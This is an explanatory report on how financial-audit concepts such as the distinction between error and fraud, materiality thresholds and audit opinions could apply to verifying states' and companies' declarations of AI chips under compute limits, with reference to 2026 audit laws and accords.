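# Error, fraud and materiality in financial auditing as a model for auditing AI compute declarations

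## What financial auditors and compute auditors check

A financial audit is an examination of a company's accounts by accountants independent of the people who prepared them. Investors and lenders rely on audits because they cannot inspect the company themselves. Researchers who study international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed similar checks on computing power, or compute. A state or company would declare its AI chips, their locations and the capacity of its data centers, and outsiders would check this compute declaration. AI chips are processors designed for the very large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models.

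Suppose that a declaration lists 100,000 chips and that other evidence, such as a supplier's sales records, points to more. The gap is called a discrepancy, a neutral term, because nobody has yet established the cause. The sales records may include chips that the buyer returned. The rules may exclude spares, or chips still in crates on the reporting date, in which case the extra chips exist and the declaration is correct. Someone may have accidentally left a building out of a spreadsheet. Or the declarant may be hiding chips. Before calling anything a violation, an auditor has to find out which of these happened and whether the missing number is large enough to matter. The finding also depends on which rule is being checked. A party that holds 110,000 chips under a limit of 150,000, and declares 100,000, has given a false count but kept within the limit.

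### A financial audit in its simplest form

A company's management prepares the accounts and remains responsible for them throughout the audit. Each line is a claim by management, for example that the goods in the warehouse exist, that customers owe the company a certain sum, or that the company owes its bank no more than the stated amount. The auditor gathers evidence for and against these claims and gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole.

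A financial auditor looks for misstatements, which are differences between what the company reports and what the reporting rules require. A misstatement may result from error, which is unintentional, or from fraud, which is the intentional use of deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. It is material if one could reasonably expect it to change a decision of those who rely on the report. The auditor's opinion provides reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the report is free of material misstatement.

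Suppose a company's stock ledger lists 1,000 pumps, one per line. To test existence, the claim that everything reported is real, the auditor picks 60 lines at random and looks for those pumps in the warehouse. If 50 of the 1,000 lines were false, the sample would miss all of them only about 4 percent of the time, so finding all 60 pumps is good evidence that the ledger doesn't contain that many false lines. It is poor evidence against three false lines, because the sample would miss all three about 83 percent of the time. The test is therefore sufficient if the auditor can tolerate three missing pumps but not fifty.

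Completeness is the claim that everything real is reported. To test it, the auditor works in the opposite direction, picking pumps off the shelves and looking for them in the ledger. Neither test can replace the other, because an auditor could find all 1,000 listed pumps without learning whether any pumps are missing from the list. If the ledger includes 40 pumps that do not exist and omits 40 that do, the totals agree even though both claims are false.

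Completeness is also the harder claim to test. The ledger is a finite list, so the auditor can draw a random sample from it and calculate the odds of missing something, but there is no list of unrecorded pumps to sample. Picking from the shelves covers only the shelves the auditor knows about, so it would miss a second warehouse that management never mentioned. To find that warehouse, the auditor needs evidence from other sources, such as rent payments, delivery notes or the pump maker's shipping records.

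### What a compute declaration would contain

The closest precedents for a compute declaration come from arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes two kinds. Under the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, states declare the amount and location of all nuclear material in their territory. Under some treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, each side reported the number, types and locations of the weapons the treaty limited, then checked the other's figures by satellite and by on-site inspections, which mostly involved simple measurement.

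Number, type and location apply directly to chips. Type matters because one new chip can do the work of several old ones, so a total of 100,000 chips is a poor guide to what the holder can do with them. The checker can also compare the declared chips with the data center's capacity, chiefly its electrical power and cooling, and would have reason to ask why a site has power for twice its declared chips. An annual declaration would also need to cover changes in stock since the previous one. The checker could then do a roll-forward, which means adding arrivals to the opening stock, subtracting retirements and transfers out, and comparing the result with the declared closing stock. The declaration also needs a rule on ownership, because if one company rents chips to another, both might list them, or neither might.

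A company could make the declaration to its own government, or a government could collect figures from companies and make the declaration to other governments. The checker might be a national regulator, a hired private firm, an international inspectorate or the other party to a treaty. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) mainly consider the last of these, and suggest reading their work as being about how the United States and China could check each other. They would first locate the chips, through self-reports and physical inspection or by monitoring the factories that make them, and then monitor the chips themselves. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras to detect the removal of declared chips. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could begin immediately wherever governments grant access,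 though they assume considerable political will. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, made deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still concluded that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement, some of them with existing hardware.

Chips suit this treatment because they are physical objects. A person can number, photograph and count them, whereas anyone with a copy of an AI model can make another by copying a file. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips and their supply chain to searching for secret data centers, because covert sites may be hard to detect, while the chip supply chain is narrow and easier to monitor. They add that chips are closer to the activity a treaty would regulate, and that distributed training lets many data centers work as one to train a model.

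Distributed training also makes it risky to exempt small sites. An agreement might leave out data centers with few chips to save inspectors work, an option Scher and Thiergart consider. They give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium site that could join others in a large training run. Twenty sites of that size hold 100,000 chips. The rules also have to define which processors count as AI chips, as United States export controls already do for their own purposes. Until the rules settle which sites and which chips to include, nobody can say whether a given count is a misstatement.

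### Who gains from a wrong number

Companies usually gain by overstating what they own. Overstating closing stock makes a company look richer and also raises its reported profit, because accountants calculate the cost of goods sold as opening stock plus purchases minus closing stock, so a higher closing figure lowers that cost. When auditors count goods in a warehouse, their usual worry is therefore existence, meaning whether the recorded goods are really there.

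A party to a compute limit has the opposite incentive. It gains by declaring fewer chips than it holds, so the concern becomes completeness, or whether the declaration includes every chip. The chips it does declare may all be real. Inspectors could match all 100,000 declared serial numbers to machines and still learn nothing about another 20,000 chips in a building that the declaration omits.

A company can make itself look healthier by leaving out debts, and an auditor who checks only the listed debts will miss the omitted ones. Auditors therefore examine bills that the company paid shortly after the end of the year and ask suppliers what it owed them. Someone holding chips under a compute limit has a similar reason to leave them off the books, so the search for unrecorded debts is probably a better guide for a compute audit than counting inventory in a warehouse.

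The incentive to overstate or understate can reverse. A company that wants a lower tax bill may understate its inventory. If an agreement set each party's future limit as a share of its opening stock of chips, the parties would gain by overstating that stock in the first declaration and understating their stock in later ones. A party could also overstate its retirements, by reporting that it had scrapped chips it still runs, to lower its declared total.

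Baker's review of nuclear inspections shows the risk of concentrating on what the declarant lists. Under an earlier system, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear facilities, focused on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Each weapons program was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon, but Iraq came close despite inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system. Inspectors now also use tips from national intelligence agencies, and in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, they face much lower political barriers to visiting a suspect site. Baker found no known major failure of the stronger system, which is encouraging, but there were at most a few known attempts at serious violation, and the record would not include a hidden site that nobody ever found.

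### Duties to declare and to audit in late 2026

News reports up to late November 2026 describe no agreement that requires a state or company to declare its AI chips. The closest in subject is the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom, signed that month to protect AI supply chains. VOA reported in *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) that the signatories will work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Smuggled chips are the kind of chips a false declaration would omit, but VOA reports no duty on the signatories to count or declare their own.

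China is not among the signatories, and its talks with the United States have dealt with other matters. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). VOA reported that by mid-November their mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised more cooperation on AI, but made no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

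Legal requirements to audit AI developers are further along. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first state law to require independent audits of the largest developers. The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The following details come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature and may differ from the final law. The Act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it meets the Act's requirements for that plan and related disclosures. The developer and auditor may not hold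 a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

Much of this comes from accountancy. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which in finance are an established body of rules but are not yet so definite in AI safety. The auditor's report must describe material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, the procedures by which a company checks its own work. The text also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless figure would not be exempt.

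The law does not mention chip counts. It refers to compute only through a threshold of 10^26 operations, which developers can reach with very different numbers of chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips reach the threshold in about 29 days and 8,000 chips reach it in about a year. The closest thing to a declaration is a disclosure statement that large developers must file from January 2027, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day that they fail to correct false information. The statement must list names, addresses, owners and contacts. The state agency that receives it may require further information, which could perhaps include information about chips, though nothing in the text suggests this.

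California has regulated the auditors instead. AB 1405, whose final text appears in CalMatters's *AB 1405* (2026), bars anyone from conducting a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 without registering with the state. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own work, and their reports must disclose material gaps in the evidence available to them. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's existing standards, including those of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, count as meeting the law's rules on independence and reporting. Ramos, who reported on the signing of both bills, writes that a companion law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems. AB 1405 has no provision on chips, and a chip count could meet its definition of a covered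 audit only if another state law first required controls over chip records.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary, as Mascellino noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. They agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside check and oversight by a board committee. Under the clauses that The Western Journal quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. An auditor could confirm all of that without learning how many chips the company runs. Nvidia has records of AI chip sales that a compute auditor would want to see, but its signature doesn't extend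 the outside check to chip counts. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard pointed out in *US AI accord*; the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

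## How auditing standards separate error from fraud

*International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), or ISA 240, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), contains the main international rules on fraud in financial audits. The revision applies to accounting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, so for a company whose year starts in January, the first accounts audited under it will be those for 2027. The text is good evidence of what auditors must do, but not of how well the rules work, because auditors have almost no experience with the revised version yet.

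In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow *AS 2401*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Auditors of private companies, charities and governments follow standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA's standards board approved a new fraud standard, SAS 151, in August 2026, according to its *New Auditing Standard Clarifies and Enhances CPAs’ Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* (2026). SAS 151 takes effect for periods ending on or after December 15, 2028, though firms may adopt it earlier.

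### Intent, deception and advantage

Paragraph 4 of ISA 240 separates fraud from error by intent, regardless of the size of the misstatement. Someone who accidentally types an extra zero and turns $1 million of sales into $10 million has made an error, while someone who invents a $200 sale to reach a bonus target has committed fraud. A careless mistake is still an error, although carelessness is no excuse under the Illinois Act.

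Intent needs some interpretation, because people can do something wrong on purpose while honestly believing it is right. Suppose an employee preparing a chip declaration deliberately leaves out 2,000 spare chips because she has misread the rule on spares. The IAASB's definition of fraud in paragraph 18 requires deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage, as well as intent. She didn't mean to mislead anyone, so her omission is an error. The same declaration would be fraudulent if she had understood the rule and hoped that nobody would notice the missing chips.

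The person who commits the fraud may be a manager, a board member, an employee or an outsider. Paragraph 5 names two types of intentional misstatement that concern the auditor:

- **Fraudulent financial reporting** means misstating or omitting something in order to deceive the people who read the accounts.
- **Misappropriation of assets** means theft, which the thief often covers up with false records.

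The IAASB gives examples of fraudulent reporting that overstate figures and others that understate them. Managers may inflate profits to get a bank loan or understate them to save tax, and a public body may underreport spending that the law limits. A party to a compute limit is in a similar position to the public body, and would commit the same type of fraud if it deliberately left a data center off its declaration. Theft could also make a declaration false. If an employee sold 500 chips and recorded them as scrapped, the declarant would be the victim, but its record of retired chips would still be wrong.

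The American definitions of fraud differ in ways that matter in borderline cases. The PCAOB defines fraud as an intentional act that results in a material misstatement, and its definition includes neither deception nor advantage. A comment letter by NASBA (2025), the association of US state accountancy boards, quotes the AICPA's draft of its new standard, which required deception that results in a misstatement, material or not. The AICPA says that the approved standard leaves the definition of fraud unchanged.

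If an employee steals ten pumps and the company notices and correctly writes off the loss, the theft is fraud under the international definition but not under the two American ones, the AICPA's and the PCAOB's, because the accounts contain no misstatement. If a finance director at a company with $50 million in profit invents a $5,000 sale for his own gain, the international and AICPA definitions both cover it, but the PCAOB's does so only if something other than its size makes it material. An AI agreement that copied the PCAOB's wording might therefore not class the deliberate omission of 50 chips out of 100,000 as fraud.

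NASBA also objected to a sentence in the AICPA's draft that describes fraud as ordinarily a breach of laws and regulations, because the definition of fraud contains no such element. Paragraph 14 of ISA 240 has the same sentence. Because of this sentence, an auditor who suspects fraud also has to follow a separate standard on breaches of the law. By January 2025 the PCAOB also had a project to consider whether to revise AS 2401 in light of recent practice.

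### Suspicion and legal findings

Auditors act on suspected fraud, but under paragraph 6 of ISA 240 they do not decide whether fraud has legally occurred. The PCAOB has the same rule. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), a staff explanation of the board's decisions, says this question belongs to courts, regulators and other legal authorities. Auditors are also poorly equipped to decide it, since they cannot seize documents or interrogate people as an investigator can.

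An auditor must act on much weaker evidence than a conviction requires. An allegation from an employee or an outsider counts as suspected fraud as soon as it comes to the auditor's attention, and the auditor then has to look into it. Unless the law forbids it, the auditor must also tell management about suspected fraud, and must tell the board if management may be involved. Under paragraph 67, the auditor must also find out whether the law requires or allows a report to an outside authority. In the United States, auditors must in some circumstances report possible fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

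Auditors have good reason to keep suspicion apart from a legal finding, because warning signs of fraud can have innocent explanations. The PCAOB gives several examples. A missing contract may be in the wrong file, two ledgers may disagree because of a bookkeeping error, a surprising ratio may reflect a change in the economy, and a person who alleges fraud may be mistaken or have a motive to lie.

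Intent is hardest to judge where the accounts depend on estimates, such as the share of customers who will never pay. The IAASB accepts that auditors have difficulty telling fraud from error in such cases. A manager can make optimistic assumptions without meaning to deceive anyone. A count of chips depends less on assumptions, but a declaration that converted different types of chip into a single measure of computing power would need them.

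### Fraud risk factors and management override

Auditors look for conditions that make fraud more likely, called fraud risk factors, which the standards sort into three groups. A person may have an incentive or be under pressure to commit fraud, as when a company is about to break the terms of a loan. There may be an opportunity, as when one employee both keeps the goods in a stockroom and updates the records. And the person may be able to rationalize the act. Under *AS 2401*, fraud need not begin as a grand plan, because managers may tell themselves that a false figure is only an aggressive reading of a complicated rule, or that they will correct it when business improves. The PCAOB adds that the stronger the pressure, the more easily people can justify fraud to themselves.

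The IAASB notes that auditors may be unable to observe one of these conditions, a person's rationalization. It also says that risk factors have often been present where frauds occurred, but an auditor can't infer from this how often they are present where no fraud occurred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 in 1,000 companies commit serious fraud, and that 18 of those 20 and 490 of the other 980 are under heavy financial pressure. A company under such pressure then has about a 3.5 percent chance of having committed serious fraud, compared with 2 percent for all companies. The pressure may justify more testing, but it is very weak evidence against any particular company.

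Incentive might be even less informative under a compute limit, because every party that wanted more chips than the limit allowed would have a reason to underdeclare. An auditor would learn more from differences in opportunity, such as who can edit the chip register.

Paragraph 40 requires auditors to treat management override as a fraud risk in every audit, however low they judge the risk to be at that company. Management override means that managers use their authority to get around the company's controls. For example, a company may require two people to sign every stock count, but a finance director can still change the total after they have signed. The controls would appear to work because both signatures would be genuine. The IAASB reasons that managers at any company can manipulate records and that nobody can predict how they will do it.

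Auditors also presume a risk of fraud in how a company records its revenue, but they can set that presumption aside in simple cases, such as a landlord with one building and one tenant. They can't set aside the risk that managers will override controls, which the IAASB treats as a risk to the accounts as a whole because override often affects many figures at once.

Every audit therefore includes three sets of tests. Auditors examine journal entries, the individual bookkeeping records from which accountants build the accounts. They review estimates for signs of management bias. They also ask whether large, unusual transactions have a genuine business purpose. *AS 2401* has close equivalents of all three.

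The PCAOB suggests checking journal entries for round numbers, entries by people who don't normally make them, and entries made at the end of the period with little explanation. The auditor must also get evidence that the list of entries is complete, since managers could otherwise withhold fraudulent ones. A compute auditor could run similar tests on a chip register, such as looking for a batch of retirements entered just before the reporting date.

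### From suspicion to a response

Paragraphs 55 to 58 of ISA 240 set out what an auditor does after identifying fraud or suspected fraud. Suppose a company's stock ledger lists 1,000 pumps. The auditor picks 60 at random and can't find four of them. The warehouse manager produces slips stating that all four are at a repair shop, but the shop tells the auditor it never received them.

The auditor first makes inquiries under paragraph 55. According to the IAASB, these should ordinarily go at least one level above those who appear to be involved, so the auditor would speak to the warehouse manager's superior, and perhaps to the board. If the company is running its own investigation, the auditor considers whether the investigators are competent and objective, and whether they are looking for the cause. Someone who reports to the warehouse manager would be a poor choice of investigator.

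The auditor also assesses any corrective action the company has taken. Deleting four pumps from the ledger would correct the number but would not fix whatever allowed someone to use false repair slips.

At this point the auditor may drop matters that are "clearly inconsequential", such as employees stealing assets of immaterial value, the example the IAASB gives. The board added this threshold after commenters on the draft complained that auditors would have to follow every step even for allegations without merit. But it refused to limit the duties from the start to fraud that could have a material effect because, it explained, auditors cannot know whether a fraud is material until they understand what happened. An auditor therefore has to understand what happened to the four pumps before dropping the matter, even though they are worth little. American auditors of listed companies must bring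 evidence of possible fraud to management's attention even when the matter seems inconsequential.

For everything else, paragraph 56 requires the partner in charge of the audit to decide whether to reassess the risks and do more testing. The partner also checks for further legal duties and considers whether the matter affects earlier audits. In the pump case, the auditors might arrive unannounced to count all 1,000 pumps, ask the repair shop to confirm every slip, and recheck last year's slips.

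Under paragraph 57, if this work shows a misstatement due to fraud, the auditor decides whether it is material. Even a small misstatement may be material if senior managers were responsible. The auditor also looks for weaknesses in the company's controls, works out what the fraud means for the rest of the audit, and reconsiders the evidence and assurances management has already given.

The difference between error and fraud affects the audit most at this last step. If the four pumps were missing because a clerk forgot to record some sales, the auditor could scale up from 4 in 60 to estimate that about 67 of the 1,000 were missing. The estimate would be rough but reasonable, because a forgetful clerk doesn't know which pumps the auditor will pick. If someone forged the slips, the estimate is much less reliable. That person may also have moved labels from one pump to another during the check,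 so the 56 pumps the auditor found are in doubt too.

The IAASB adds that a fraud is unlikely to be an isolated event, which it infers from the incentives, opportunities and rationalizations behind fraud, without giving figures. The inference seems reasonable for a warehouse manager who has found a method that works, but it is weaker for someone who stole once in an emergency. In both cases, the auditor has reason to check the other work of the people involved.

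Paragraph 58 applies when the auditor concludes that the accounts are materially misstated because of fraud, or cannot get enough evidence to tell. The auditor must then work out what this means for the audit opinion and, if appropriate, take legal advice.

In exceptional cases the auditor may consider resigning, for example if the company refuses to deal with a fraud, even an immaterial one. The IAASB notes that many public sector auditors cannot resign because the law obliges them to do the audit. An international inspectorate might well be in the same position, and would then need a way to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

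### The four kinds of opinion

ISA 240 refers financial auditors to a companion standard, ISA 705 (Revised), for how their findings affect the audit opinion. If the auditor has enough evidence and finds no material misstatement, the opinion is unmodified, or "clean". Otherwise the auditor chooses among three modified opinions, depending on whether the problem is a known misstatement or a lack of evidence, and on whether it is pervasive. A pervasive problem runs through much of the accounts, affects a substantial part of them, or is fundamental to understanding them.

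| Extent of the problem | The accounts contain a material misstatement | The auditor cannot get enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Material but not pervasive | Qualified opinion | Qualified opinion |
| Material and pervasive | Adverse opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a stated problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that the accounts as a whole are wrong. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion on them.

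If an auditor finds that a company with $100 million in assets has overstated one warehouse's stock by $6 million, and management will not correct the figure, a qualified opinion is likely. If false stock accounts for $70 million of the assets, the opinion will almost certainly be adverse. Suppose instead that a fire has destroyed the records and contents of the warehouses that supposedly held that $70 million of stock. The auditor has no proof that the figure is false and no adequate evidence that it is true, so a disclaimer of opinion is likely.

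Auditors need the option of a disclaimer because approving or condemning a company's accounts can mislead when evidence is missing. Without it, they would have to condemn a company whose records had burned, or approve one that had refused them access. Approving the second company would also reward obstruction, since a company could get a clean opinion by withholding the evidence against it. With a disclaimer, the auditor can withhold approval without having to prove deception.

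Reporting that evidence is missing does not accuse anyone of fraud, though the reason it is missing can be a warning sign. In one of the IAASB's examples, managers make it difficult for auditors to reach records, buildings and staff, and the partner in charge takes this as a sign that they may be concealing fraud. Under paragraph 10, auditors may not settle for less than persuasive evidence merely because fraud is hard to detect. Likewise, if inspectors could not enter one hall of a data center, they would report the chips in that hall as unverified rather than accept the declared number for lack of proof against it.

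### Whether auditors are responsible for detecting fraud

The IAASB received 89 responses to its draft of the revised standard. Some respondents wanted the standard to make clear that auditors are not responsible for detecting fraud. They argued that paragraph 2, which sets out the auditor's responsibilities, didn't explicitly mention detecting fraud, and that paragraph 6 left it to others to decide whether fraud had occurred. The IAASB notes that few respondents shared this view.

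The board rejected it. An auditor must obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. The IAASB therefore considers detecting material misstatements due to fraud part of the job, and says paragraph 6 only relieves auditors of making legal findings. The argument from paragraph 6 is weak, because an auditor can discover that 300 pumps do not exist, and that someone forged the papers for them, without deciding whether anyone is guilty of a crime.

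The dissenters' argument about the limits of an audit was stronger. The IAASB itself accepts that auditors are more likely to miss a material misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, and that fraud by managers is harder to detect than fraud by employees. People who commit fraud hide it, and several may agree on the same false story. Auditors don't have to test documents for forgery, but they must investigate if something suggests a document is not authentic. The PCAOB warns that tests that are good at finding errors may not find fraud.

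Other respondents worried that, because the draft described the auditor's duties before management's, readers might conclude that auditors had the main responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud. The IAASB kept the new order and replied that the balance of responsibilities had not changed. Paragraph 3 still gives the primary responsibility to management and the company's board. All 16 IAASB members voted for the final standard, which also strengthens the rules on professional skepticism.

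US regulators take a similar position. In the PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources*, the auditor's responsibility centers on fraud that makes the accounts materially inaccurate or incomplete. The SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* adds that many auditing standards besides *AS 2401* require auditors to consider fraud.

Much of the dispute arises because "detecting fraud" can mean finding every fraud or only those that materially distort the accounts. The IAASB requires only the second, and doesn't promise that auditors will succeed. Paragraph 2 of the final standard still doesn't use the word "detect". The board's clearest statement that detection is part of the auditor's job is in the staff's explanation, which isn't binding on auditors.

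An auditor's duty is to plan and perform the audit properly. Missing a $3,000 theft at a large company usually does not breach that duty, and missing $300 million of invented stock may breach it, but only if a proper audit would have found the fraud. The discovery of a large fraud therefore does not by itself show that the audit was bad.

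## How materiality thresholds are set

Auditors set a monetary threshold for materiality before they start testing. When they find misstatements, they also consider how each one arose and what it might conceal.

### The reasonable investor

The American legal test for materiality comes from two Supreme Court decisions, TSC Industries v. Northway (1976) and Basic v. Levinson (1988). The PCAOB's *AS 2105*, which covers materiality in planning the audit of a listed company, quotes the test from TSC Industries. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. Materiality therefore depends on circumstances as well as amounts. A $2 million error could be material at a company that is close to breaking the terms of a loan and immaterial at another with the same profit.

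Lawyers attach weight to the word "would" in the materiality test. John White, a former director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, told an SEC advisory committee in March 2024 that the test is not a "could" standard, as Ho reported in *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024). If companies had to disclose everything that could conceivably matter, they would overwhelm shareholders with trivial information to protect themselves from lawsuits.

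Outside the United States, many auditors follow ISA 320. Under New Zealand's edition, the External Reporting Board's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 320* (2026), a misstatement is material if it "could reasonably be expected" to influence users' economic decisions. Read literally, this test is easier to meet than the American one, although the word "reasonably" narrows the difference.

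Under ISA 320, auditors consider the needs of users as a group and ignore the special needs of individuals. They may assume that users know something about business, read the accounts with reasonable care and understand that some figures are estimates. For a public body, the main users are often legislators and regulators, who may make decisions other than economic ones. A compute declaration would have similar readers, since governments would use it to judge whether another party was keeping to a limit.

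### From the legal test to an amount of money

The legal test doesn't set a numerical threshold, but auditors need one to plan their work. *Materiality and its Practicalities*, by the accountancy body CPA Ireland, explains that a lower threshold requires larger samples. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to set materiality for the accounts as a whole at a specified amount.

Auditors usually start with a percentage of a benchmark, which for a for-profit company is often profit before tax. If profit varies widely from year to year, they may instead use revenue or a normal level of profit based on past results. The percentage depends on the benchmark. For example, the XRB text gives 5 percent of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1 percent of revenue or spending for a non-profit body, though an auditor may raise or lower these figures.

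Suppose a manufacturer has a pre-tax profit of $100 million. Its auditor might set these thresholds:

| Threshold | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | 5 percent of profit | $5 million |
| Performance materiality | 75 percent of overall materiality | $3.75 million |
| Clearly trivial level | 5 percent of overall materiality | $250,000 |

All three percentages are common practice, not rules, though the large audit firms include the first in their manuals. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) cites a review by Eilifsen and Messier, who found that six of the eight largest firms expect, suggest or require the use of 5 percent of pre-tax income. The manuals also cap the misstatements an auditor may tolerate at 50 to 90 percent of that amount.

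Performance materiality leaves room for misstatements that the auditor has not found. If the auditor planned every test to catch only misstatements of $5 million or more, the tests could miss misstatements of $2 million each in stock, sales and unpaid bills, which together exceed overall materiality. ISA 320 calls the probability of this aggregation risk. Planning the tests around $3.75 million makes the auditor look harder, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since two undetected misstatements of $3 million would still total $6 million.

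The PCAOB uses the term "tolerable misstatement" for much the same threshold. Auditors must take into account the misstatements they found in earlier years when they set it, so a history of errors is a reason to choose a lower figure. If a company has several sites, they must also set a lower threshold for each site than for the whole company, because small errors at many sites can add up.

Some items need a lower threshold of their own, commonly executive pay and transactions with related parties. Investors may care about a $200,000 contract with a director's family business, even though a $200,000 error in the stock count would not interest them.

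The thresholds can also change during the audit. If the manufacturer's profit turns out to be $60 million instead of $100 million, the same percentages give overall materiality of $3 million and performance materiality of $2.25 million. The auditor then has to consider whether the earlier tests were sensitive enough.

Auditors don't have to list misstatements below the "clearly trivial" level. The PCAOB's *AS 2810*, which covers the evaluation of audit results, requires this level to be of a smaller order of magnitude than materiality, so a misstatement can be immaterial without being clearly trivial. Misstatements below the level must also be inconsequential when added together. In the example, 21 misstatements of $240,000 would total just over $5 million if all of them inflated profit. An auditor who noticed this pattern could not ignore it merely because each item was below $250,000. If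 there is any doubt whether a misstatement is trivial, the auditor must treat it as not trivial.

### Adding up the misstatements

Under ISA 450, auditors consider how the misstatements they find affect the rest of the audit, and how any left uncorrected affect the accounts, according to ACCA's student article *Evaluation of misstatements*. Auditors classify misstatements as factual, judgmental or projected, terms that aCOWtancy's study guide *Auditor Objectives* defines.

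A factual misstatement is one that is not in doubt. Suppose the manufacturer recorded the same $1.2 million sale twice, which inflated its profit by that amount.

A judgmental misstatement arises when the auditor considers one of management's estimates unreasonable or an accounting policy inappropriate. Suppose the manufacturer expects customers to leave $2.6 million of their debts unpaid, but the evidence supports a figure between $4 million and $5 million. Under AS 2810, the misstatement is $1.4 million, the difference between management's estimate and the nearest reasonable figure. If management had chosen $4 million, there would ordinarily be no misstatement. But if it chose the most flattering reasonable figure for every estimate in the accounts, the auditor would have to consider whether management was biased.

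A projected misstatement is an estimate of the errors in items that the auditor did not test. Suppose the auditor checks $10 million of a company's $60 million of stock and finds that the company has overstated its value by $300,000, or 3 percent. The $300,000 is a factual misstatement. If the company overstated the other $50 million at the same rate, the projected misstatement is a further $1.5 million.

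| Misstatement | Type | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sale recorded twice | Factual | $1.2 million too high |
| Errors in the tested stock | Factual | $0.3 million too high |
| Estimate of unpaid debts | Judgmental | $1.4 million too high |
| Likely errors in the untested stock | Projected | $1.5 million too high |
| Total | | $4.4 million too high |

The total is below $5 million, but only $600,000 remains to cover whatever the auditor has missed. If that leaves too much risk, the PCAOB requires the auditor either to do more testing or to make sure management has corrected enough of the misstatements. Correcting the duplicate sale and the estimate of unpaid debts would bring the total down to $1.8 million.

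Auditors must tell management about misstatements promptly so that it can correct them. They also look at which ones it chooses to correct. If management corrects errors that understated profit but leaves those that overstated it, the PCAOB treats this as a form of bias. Another warning sign is when management finds new adjustments that offset the auditor's.

### Why 5 percent is only a first step

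In the 1990s, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt complained that some companies deliberately recorded errors below the usual percentage thresholds and then excused them as immaterial (quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*). At his request, SEC staff wrote *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), known as SAB 99.

The bulletin begins with a company whose misstatements together overstate its net income by 4 percent. Management and the auditor conclude that the misstatements are immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5 percent. The SEC staff reject this reasoning and write that relying only on a percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". They accept 5 percent as the basis for a preliminary assumption, but the company and its auditor must then consider all the relevant circumstances.

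SAB 99 lists nine circumstances that may make a small misstatement material. Several concern a boundary that a small change can cross. A misstatement may turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, secure a bonus for managers, or conceal a breach of a loan agreement or a regulation. Suppose the manufacturer's managers receive bonuses if profit reaches $100 million, and it reports that amount when its true profit is $98 million. The $2 million misstatement is well below the $5 million threshold, but without it the managers would not have received their bonuses.

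A small misstatement may also be material because it hides a change in a trend, affects an important part of the business or conceals an unlawful transaction. An error is more likely to be material if the company could have measured the item precisely. A $1 million error in a bank balance is therefore harder to excuse than one in the estimated cost of a lawsuit, and a chip count is more like the bank balance.

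Misstatements that cancel out can still be material. If a company overstates both its revenue and its expenses by $30 million, its profit is correct, but the business looks larger than it is. The SEC staff therefore want companies to consider each misstatement separately before adding them together. They also advise particular care before offsetting an error in an estimate against an error in an amount the company can measure exactly.

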